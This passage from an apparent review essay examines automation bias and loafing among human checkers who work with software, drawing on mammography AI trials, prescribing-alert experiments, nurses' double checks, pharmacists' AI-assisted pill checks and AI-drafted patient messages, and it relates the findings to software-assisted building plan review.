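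Cymek suggests that workload explains why the chemical plant produced so much more loafing than the letter search. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise found that complacency appears when tasks compete. But an older experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek also describes, counts against relying on a light workload to prevent loafing. Participants reviewed a document for errors and had no other task, yet they spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had reviewed it first. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. Reviewing a document is closer to plan review than running a chemical plant is.

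*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for keeping checkers apart. In the study, 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and the pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. In the letter search, though, blinding made little difference to the combined result.

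### Professional readers of mammograms

Most of these experiments used small groups of students in a single session. The participants also knew that researchers were studying them, which tends to reduce loafing. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers expect motivation to fall more on long, routine shifts with little feedback, and Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers. That is a prediction, but there is evidence from breast screening, where professionals check each other's work every day.

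In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others show it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices in the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had passed her as normal, the second recalled her 2.32% of the time if the decision was visible and 2.33% if it was hidden.

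So a visible flag seems to have swayed the second reader, but a visible pass did not. We would expect the reverse if passes were the greater danger. This is only partly reassuring, because nearly all the women whom the first reader passed were healthy, so second readers could have caught fewer of the missed cancers without visibly changing the 2.3%. The whole process found nearly the same share of cancers under both practices, 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. But the centres chose their own practice, and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they had no earlier decision to sway them. Other differences between the centres may therefore be hiding an effect of blinding.

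A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), which Cooper and colleagues summarise, did find a benefit from blinding. Screening found 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's assessment and 76% when they could. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, while the English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group. An independent second opinion does more good if the programme acts on it. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%.

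How much a second reader defers may depend on who read first. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 Scottish cases in which second readers could look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it had only 11 readers and no record of who had looked at the first opinion.

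A partner's reputation can stop influencing people once they see the partner's mistakes. Cymek describes a simulated inspection of copper parts in which some second inspectors heard that their partner was highly experienced, while others heard nothing about the partner's skill. The partner found only 66% of the flaws, and the two groups did equally well.

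## Mammograms that software marks as normal

In the English and Scottish records, both readers of a mammogram were people. Some screening programmes now use software as well, and some of that software marks examinations as normal for the radiologist, much as a plan-checking tool marks a stair compliant. Breast screening is also useful for research because a cancer that everyone missed usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, so researchers can eventually count many of the false passes.

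### Older software that left cancers unmarked

The formula behind the break-even rule came out of research on computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks features of a mammogram that might be cancer. After a British trial of one such tool, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues ran two further studies to see what happened when the software was wrong, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). In the first study, 20 film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output, and in the second, other readers judged the same cases without it.

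The readers who had the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers had deliberately included many such failures, so the result doesn't mean the tool did harm in ordinary use. A standard analysis of the original trial had found no net effect on detection. But AuntMinnieEurope quoted Alberdi in 2008 as saying, "We found that the computer was biasing people's decisions."

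American clinics adopted CAD on a large scale anyway. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit everyone had assumed. Today's AI systems use different technology and have matched or beaten radiologists in tests on past mammograms, but there is still the question of how their results affect the scrutiny of the person reading beside them.

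### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for recording how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

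The study doesn't measure how much harm a real system does, because the experimenters made up the suggestions and deliberately got 12 of the last 40 wrong. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right by themselves. Following a wrong suggestion also wouldn't always mean missing a cancer, because some were too high and would instead lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes findings from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that they suggest a hypothesis but don't demonstrate it.

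The high error rate could also have made the problem look smaller than it is, since frequent errors help keep people alert. With a more accurate system, radiologists would see far fewer wrong suggestions but might follow a larger share of them.

### How far experience protects a reader

The very experienced radiologists did better than the others, though they still got more than half of the 12 wrong. Later studies also found that experience helps, at least against recommendations that a reader can examine and reject. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. When readers saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists,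 so this gap could easily reflect differences between individuals. Across all six readers, the rate was 36.1% when they saw the recommendation first and 33.9% when they saw it after making an initial decision, so deciding first made little difference.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a sharper contrast between the least and most experienced readers. Nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. The software raised at least one false alarm in half of the scans. In 63% of their ratings without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that the places with false alarms were clear. With the software, this fell to 23%. The three most experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings with or without the software.

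These scans tested readers' responses to false alarms, not to misses. All the readers worked faster with the software, and many assumed its makers had tuned it to miss very little, so they didn't worry much about misses. A senior radiologist can look at a false alarm and recognise a harmless bend in an artery, but when the software overlooks something, nothing on the screen prompts the same judgement.

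### Cancers that a real AI overlooked

The closest laboratory test of a false pass is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI did badly. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

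Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when reading alone and 39% when reading with the AI. The THERP formula gives a dependence *a* of about 0.45, higher than for Skitka's students or the people who inspected circuit boards after a robot. The mammogram readers were professionals with long experience, doing a task they do at work.

The loss is four to five cancers per reader. To offset this, a reader would have had to find about 17 percentage points more of the 26 cancers that the AI marked. In ordinary screening, the required gain would be much smaller if the AI missed fewer than 14 in 40 cancers.

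In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the team as saying that the readers searched less when the AI had failed to highlight the right area. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second in those cases, compared with 0.47 when they read alone. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they had found before. Like the students inspecting circuit boards, these readers may have looked at the right place without taking in what was there.

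Looking at less of an image isn't always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked radiologists' eyes over 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the radiologists were more accurate with AI, even though they spent less time on the parts of the breast it had not flagged.

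The Nottingham result may have another explanation. Everyone read without the AI first and with it second, so anything else that changed over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. Readers correctly passed 21% of the healthy mammograms with false marks in the first round and 39% in the second. If they had simply obeyed the marks, they would have passed fewer the second time. They seem to have become less willing to recall anyone, which alone would have made them miss some of the 14 cancers.

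The AI's scores may have caused that reluctance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software had placed three false marks, with low scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Readers may take a low score as reassurance. If so, a plan-checking tool that labels a stair "low risk" could have the same effect as one that passes it.

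### Letting a suspicion go

A larger Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), shows the same reluctance and reports both losses and gains. It used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists carried out the full process of two readings and a consensus discussion, first without AI and then with it six weeks later.

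| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 379) | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy women correctly passed (of 379) | 255 | 326 | 364 |
| Average time for two readings | 21 seconds | 13 seconds | – |

With the AI, the radiologists gained 16 cancer detections and lost 39, so they found 23 fewer cancers than they had unaided. By the break-even rule, they would have matched their unaided result by keeping all 261 cancers the AI flagged and catching 46 of the 118 it missed. This is one of the few cases so far in which people did worse with AI than alone, at least in cancers found.

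They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, a change like that would spare a very large number of women unnecessary tests. But the radiologists in the study were unusually suspicious to begin with. They passed only 67% of the healthy women, probably because they had noticed how many cancers were on the list, whereas radiologists had passed 98% of the same women at their original screening. The AI brought their decisions closer to normal practice, but it also led them to miss some cancers.

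The radiologists had been unsure about most of the suspicions they dropped. In 168 readings with the AI, a radiologist did not flag an examination that they had flagged without it. In 161 of these, the original rating had been a 3, the middle of the five-point scale. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. The radiologists seem more likely to have deferred to the software than to have failed to look, but six weeks had passed between the readings, so we can't be sure that they noticed the same feature both times. A plan reviewer would face a similar decision if a stair seemed slightly too steep on a drawing the software had passed.

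### Tumour cells and a second opinion

Automation bias is hard to measure because deferring to software is sometimes reasonable. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

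The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but it also led to what the researchers count as automation bias in 7% of the estimates. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a certain kind of DNA test. They counted automation bias when the expert had been right without the AI, the AI was wrong, and the expert's final estimate was then wrong too.

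The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right and nobody could have been misled. The share among the AI's wrong answers must be higher. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images, for example, it would be 28%. But some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert whose true opinion is close to 25% may give an estimate above it one day and below it another. Nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this.

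Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. *Stuck on Suggestions* presents this as an anchoring effect, in which people give too much weight to a number they have been shown, but it also notes that giving equal weight to good, independent advice is generally rational. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because nobody can call the reliance excessive without working out how much weight the AI's estimate deserved.

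### The "normal" tag in German screening

In all of these experiments, people knew they were in a study and the software made far more mistakes than it would in practice. The PRAIM study examined AI in everyday German screening, covering 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

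In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. The software is made by Vara, a Berlin company with which some of the study's authors are affiliated. It adds two things to this process.

Before anyone reads the images, the software tags the examinations it considers least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists can see the tag in their worklist. It tagged 56.7% of examinations this way. Plan reviewers face this kind of first pass too.

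The other is the safety net, in which the radiologist reads first and the software checks the result. When the software rates an examination as highly suspicious, as it did for about 1.5% of them, it doesn't show this rating while the radiologist reads. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious. It shows the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to look again. All other examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

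Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which was found in 1.4 per 1,000 women with the AI and 0.8 in the control group. This early form of cancer doesn't always progress, so some of the additional cancers may never have caused harm.

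Most of the gain seems to have come from the safety net. It showed 2,233 alerts and radiologists accepted 1,077, so they did not accept its alerts automatically. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say would otherwise have been missed. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

### Sixteen seconds

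Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. The tag may have made them read faster, but the software tags the examinations that look least suspicious, and radiologists probably read those quickly anyway. Reading times from the control group could have settled the question, but the researchers lacked the technical means to record them.

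The software certainly made hurrying easy. One tab in the viewer listed only the tagged examinations, one after another, for faster reading.

It may also have been sensible for radiologists to spend less time on mammograms that the software rated normal. In the control group, where radiologists did not see the tag when reporting, they found cancer in 0.23 of every 1,000 examinations rated normal and in 12.5 of every 1,000 others. That difference of more than 50 times justifies reading the normal-rated examinations faster, though we can't tell from these figures how much faster.

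### Cancers found behind the tag

The software rated every examination, including those in the control group, whose radiologists did not see the rating. We can therefore compare what radiologists found with and without the tag in the examinations that the software rated normal. We calculated the unadjusted rates below ourselves from the counts that Eisemann and colleagues published.

| Examinations the software rated normal | AI group | Control group |
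|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsied | 82 (0.53 per 1,000) | 86 (0.80 per 1,000) |
| Cancer found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

The AI group found cancer in these examinations a little more than half as often as the control group. Because there were only 45 cancers in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from about 0.31 to 1.00. The true detection rate could be about 70% lower in the AI group or practically the same.

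The share of tagged examinations that radiologists sent to the consensus conference was almost unchanged. It should also have fallen if they had stopped paying attention to these examinations. This is evidence against a general loss of attention, but it is weaker than it might seem, because a second reader who didn't know about the tag may have referred examinations that a reader who did know would have passed. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists was using the AI viewer. The other did not see the AI's results and could still refer the examination.

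The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to attention. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some chose after seeing the tag. They read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom functions and partly because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone used the same viewer. The control group therefore got more of the suspicious examinations, which is why the unadjusted detection rates, 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, are closer together than the adjusted ones.

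Looking only at examinations rated normal removes much, but not all, of this problem. An examination counted towards the AI group only if at least one radiologist submitted the report from the AI viewer. A radiologist who opened a tagged examination, saw something worrying and switched to the other software to report it could have moved a cancer into the control group. If this had happened often, we would expect more referrals to consensus in the control group, but there were not. Some radiologists also used the AI viewer much more than others, and they may differ in skill or in the women they screen.

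Eisemann and colleagues wrote that the tag "may exploit automation bias" and help to reduce the recall rate, since radiologists would be less likely to recall a healthy woman whose examination the AI had marked as normal. The counts don't support this, because radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged examinations when they could see the tag, though that comparison is also unadjusted. A tag that discourages false recalls will presumably discourage some correct ones too, because the radiologist can't know which are which.

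### Sixteen cancers against 204

If the AI group had found cancers in tagged examinations at the control group's rate, it would have found about 36 instead of 20. If automation bias explains that whole difference, the tag led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the safety net led them to find 204. The second check may well have become weaker, but the women screened were still better off on this measure.

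The loss is small because the software tagged so few cancers as normal. Of the 1,202 cancers found in the control group, it had rated 25 (2%) as normal. The Nottingham experiment was designed so that the software missed 35%. Among these cancers, the number found fell by about 45% in both studies, although the German figure is too uncertain for the match to mean much. A fall of that size among 2% of cancers reduces the total found by about 1%.

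The case for a second check of tagged examinations rests on the 20 women in the AI group whose cancers radiologists found in them. Radiologists found about one cancer for every 7,700 tagged examinations and recalled about 95 women for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with the 17.6% they observed, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

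A building department can't assume that reduced scrutiny will do as little harm with its own tool. Vara's software tags an examination only when its confidence is high and leaves about four in ten untagged, so a radiologist has no reason to treat the absence of a tag as a pass. A plan-checking tool that passes everything it doesn't flag will pass far more faults. In the earlier example, the software finds 70 of 100 faults and passes the other 30, while a reviewer working without it would find 85 of the 100. If the reviewer's catch rate on the 30 passed faults fell by 45%, from 85% to 47%, the reviewer and software together would find 84 faults, one fewer than the reviewer alone.

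The 20 and the 25 also include only the cancers that somebody found. If radiologists overlooked others in mammograms tagged as normal, those women received a normal result. Eisemann and colleagues planned to use two to three years of follow-up to look for cancers diagnosed after screening and to check whether radiologists had been right to reject more than a thousand safety-net alerts.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

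The Swedish MASAI trial has already counted the cancers that surfaced later. It also avoids the problem of self-selection, because it randomly assigned how each woman's mammogram was read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening with two radiologists. For the other half, AI sorted the examinations by risk to assign each one to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to see.

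The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these tumours grew after the screening, but others were already visible and everybody missed them. Interval cancers are the closest thing in medicine to a count of false passes that the second check also missed.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met that standard. It doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, but it makes a large increase unlikely. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Sánchez.

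Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, while the share of healthy women correctly passed was 98.5% in both groups. The improvement in cancers found is real, but part of it may reflect how researchers calculate the share, which is the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Adding the interval cancers to the rates Sánchez gives for cancers found at screening (6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without) brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.8 per 1,000. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group probably have counterparts in the control group that will be found at the next screening, and a few may never have caused any trouble. The rate of interval cancers is a safer guide, and it differed much less between the groups.

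MASAI is the best evidence so far that a screening programme can reduce the human check without worsening the combined result of radiologists and software. It can't show how carefully the radiologists read the low-risk examinations. They may have been as thorough as before, or less careful, with the software's additional finds making up for it. To tell which, researchers would need to plant examinations with known cancers and have radiologists read them with and without seeing the AI's assessment.

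## Prescriptions that raise no alert, and nurses' double checks

Prescribing software usually works more like plan checking than like mammogram software, which estimates how suspicious an image looks. When a doctor enters a medicine, the program compares it with written rules about doses, allergies and drugs that are dangerous together, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. If the order breaks none, or if nobody wrote the rule that applies, the doctor sees no alert and carries on.

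### A dangerous medicine and no alert

David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, of Macquarie University in Sydney, and several colleagues tested what people do when the alert fails to appear. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree entered prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

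The program included a drug reference with the information needed to find the error. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students always to double-check against the reference. For three patients, the alerts were off, and the students knew it. For another three, the software gave an alert only for the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine but gave a false alert for a safe one.

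| Software | Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | Students left out a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No alert for the error, false alarm for a safe medicine | 77.8% | 64.3% |

So the students caught 22% of the errors, but they caught 51% when the alerts were off. The THERP formula gives an *a* of about 0.56, higher than for Skitka's students, the circuit board inspectors or the Nottingham mammogram readers. These students had one main task and no time limit, although researchers had mostly thought that automation bias needed several competing tasks. Each of them used the alerts for only six patients, so they had little time to get used to a reliable tool.

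The design makes it hard to say how much of the loss came from the missing alert alone. Every error the software missed came with a false alarm for another medicine in the same order, and a student who had just dealt with that alarm may have assumed the software had found the problem. A plan-checking tool could have the same effect if it flags a door and passes the stair next to it.

The students were also beginners. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair or worse, and they missed half the errors when they worked without software. An experienced doctor would presumably start from a higher *h* and might lose less.

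Such software could still do more good than harm, depending on how many errors it detects. The students acted on about 92% of the correct alerts and caught 22% of the errors that raised none. At those rates, they would find more errors with the software than without it if it detected more than about 41% of all errors. If they had caught none of the errors it missed, the threshold would have been 56%. These figures leave out the safe medicines that patients would go without because of false alarms, an effect that was large in the experiment.

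### Whether the students looked anything up

The program logged every page of the drug reference that a student opened. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used this log to measure the checking itself. They left out the orders in which the experimenters had interrupted the student, which left 240 orders for each setting of the software.

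With the alerts off, students opened the page about the dangerous medicine in 47% of orders. When the software was on but gave no alert for that medicine, they opened it in 15%. But when the software wrongly flagged a medicine, they opened the page about it 49% of the time.

Opening the page helped, but less than one might hope. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Software | Error caught when the student opened the page | Error caught when the student did not |
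|---|---|---|
| Off | 73 of 113 | 54 of 127 |
| No alert for the error | 20 of 37 | 35 of 203 |

The right-hand column is more surprising. With the alerts off, students who never opened the page still caught 54 errors, presumably because they already knew that the medicine was unsafe. With the software on but silent, many more students didn't open the page, but they caught only 35. So students looked up less when the software was silent, and they also seem to have made less use of what they knew, which wouldn't show up in a log of opened pages.

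When alerts were on but none appeared, nearly half of the students who opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous medicine. Some of this is ordinary error, since 35% did the same with the alerts off.

The log also recorded reading time. In orders where students opened at least one page of the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 27% when the software was wrong and 18% when it was right. The 18% is reasonable, because a student with a correct alert needs to read less to reach the right decision.

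Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the additional errors. The researchers decided which orders had working alerts, so the experiment shows that the software caused students to open fewer pages. But it doesn't establish that this caused the errors, because students chose when to open a page. Those who already suspected a medicine may have been more likely to look it up, which would make opening the page seem more useful than it was.

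### Longer orders and interruptions

Students showed no more bias with eight medicines than with three, and no more when the researchers interrupted them to make them calculate a dose, though the researchers had expected both. Of the errors for which the software gave no alert, students missed 79% in short orders, 79% in interrupted ones and 75% in long ones.

This is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because the long orders were barely harder to check correctly. With the alerts off, students missed 48% of errors in long orders and 46% in short ones. They did find the long orders more demanding, and they spent a smaller share of their time on the reference, 20% compared with 34%. Given the median time per order, that works out to roughly a minute of reading in both cases. If that estimate is about right, students spent as long reading about eight medicines as they had earlier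 spent on three. A plan reviewer who spends about as long checking a large building as a small one would be doing something similar.

Overload doesn't seem to explain the missed errors either. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises another analysis of the same experiment, in which Lyell and colleagues found that students who missed errors had experienced a lower mental load than students who caught them. The students who missed errors had apparently put less thought into the order, despite having capacity to spare.

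### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have had a second person check medicines for decades. Before a child receives a dose, a second nurse often has to confirm the drug, the amount and the calculation. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order and hears nothing from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on some of the answer, such as the drug's name. A plan reviewer's check is also primed if the reviewer can see the software's marks.

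Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied how nurses double-check medication in practice. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* relies on their data when it recommends keeping the two checks separate. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Someone who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what each child received with the medical record.

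Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently double-checked only 36 of them (1%), although the policy explained independence at length and included a flow chart. Another 92.5% had a primed check, and the remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. The count includes departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses, so most of these errors were not disastrous. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

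The data don't establish that primed checks are useless or that independent ones would work. The comparison group had only 231 doses, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose was simple. If so, the unchecked doses should have had fewer errors to begin with, and similar error rates could hide a real benefit from checking. Nurses may also have skipped the check when they were rushed, which would bias the comparison the other way. The observers counted errors in the doses that children received, which leaves out mistakes the second nurse caught and corrected in time. The error rates therefore reflect both how often mistakes were made and how often they were caught, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. There were also only 36 independent checks, far too few for a reliable comparison.

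Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy made a double check optional. Among these, the checked doses had 29 errors per 100 and the unchecked doses had 37, a difference that remained statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse asks for it because something seems uncertain. But the nurses who asked for checks were also less likely to be multitasking, and they may be more careful in general.

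The wider literature doesn't establish whether double checks reduce medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

A randomised simulation published in March 2026 comes closer to an answer because the researchers planted the errors and so knew how many there were. The 82 nurses came from two children's hospitals and worked both alone and with an independent second check. Single checks found 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks found 77.7%. Two equally skilled nurses whose misses were unrelated would have found about 89%.

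Only experienced nurses benefited from the double check, finding 82.5% of errors with it and 63.2% without it. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 67.0% with it and 73.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did markedly worse as the first checker in a pair than alone, which suggests social loafing. Blinding apparently doesn't always prevent loafing, although it seemed to in Cymek's letter search. The simulation had no primed checks for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much independence itself helps.

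Nurses prime each other even though the policy forbids it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, describes primed checks as a way of getting the two required signatures when staff are short. Some nurses also thought a full check was pointless for a familiar patient on an unchanged dose. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Moray and Inagaki might well agree with that nurse, as long as nothing has changed since Wednesday. A plan reviewer seeing the same townhouse design for the fifth time will probably reason the same way.

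### Pharmacists checking pills with AI

Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle, a pharmacist compares the pills inside with the prescription. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested an AI aid for this task in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty American pharmacists each judged 100 photographs of filled bottles with the AI and 100 without it. Half saw only the AI's assessment of whether the pills matched in features such as colour and imprint. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence.

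Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI had passed a wrong bottle, they rejected 76.7% with the simple display and 83.3% with the chart. Each pharmacist saw only two false passes, so the percentages for the two displays each describe 30 decisions, with 23 correct rejections for the simple display and 25 for the chart. Lester and colleagues present the chart as a safeguard against bad advice, but a difference of two rejections is too small to justify choosing one display over the other.

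There is also no clear evidence that the pharmacists checked less well than they did without the AI. The wrong bottles that the AI passed may have been harder to spot than the average wrong bottle. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model of the same design was run on test images, 93% of its mistakes confused pills of the same colour and shape, which people would also confuse.

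The combined result improved, with pharmacists and AI together rejecting about 91% of all 24 wrong bottles when the display was simple and 95% when it showed the chart. However, pharmacists also rejected more good bottles when the AI wrongly flagged them.

The pharmacists did much better than the medical students, possibly in part because of the task's layout. The correct pill was on the screen next to the photograph, so they could check the AI at a glance, whereas the students had to open a page and read it. The pharmacists' qualifications may also have helped, as may the frequency of errors. The researchers had chosen images on which the AI was wrong 21% of the time, which often reminded the pharmacists that it could fail, and nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong, compared with about 1.5% of prescriptions in ordinary dispensing.

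### Doctors checking messages drafted by AI

Doctors now also check text that AI has written, such as replies to patients. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as a move from decision-maker to reviewer and doubts that people will always review well.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

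No group wrote its own replies, so nobody knows how many mistakes the doctors would have made unaided. The break-even rule also doesn't apply directly, because prescribing software checks for errors a person has made, while a drafting tool introduces new ones. For a drafting tool, the fair comparison is between the mistakes left after review and those in replies that doctors write themselves.

Clinicians may be more selective in everyday work than they were in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, from system logs, that 75 health professionals in a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. This figure doesn't measure how carefully they read the replies they used.

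Human checks can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. A smoke alarm missing from a drawing is hard to spot for the same reason.

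### From a prescription to a set of drawings

Of all these tasks, prescribing with alerts is the most like plan review with software. In both, a program applies written rules and gives no warning of a fault that no rule covers. A doctor who sees no alert can't tell whether the software checked the order and found it safe or had no rule for it. A "compliant" mark on a stair is clearer, but only if the tool leaves unmarked everything it hasn't checked. A plan-checking tool that works from drawings can also fail by measuring the stair incorrectly, whereas the prescribing program receives the drug's name and dose as typed entries.

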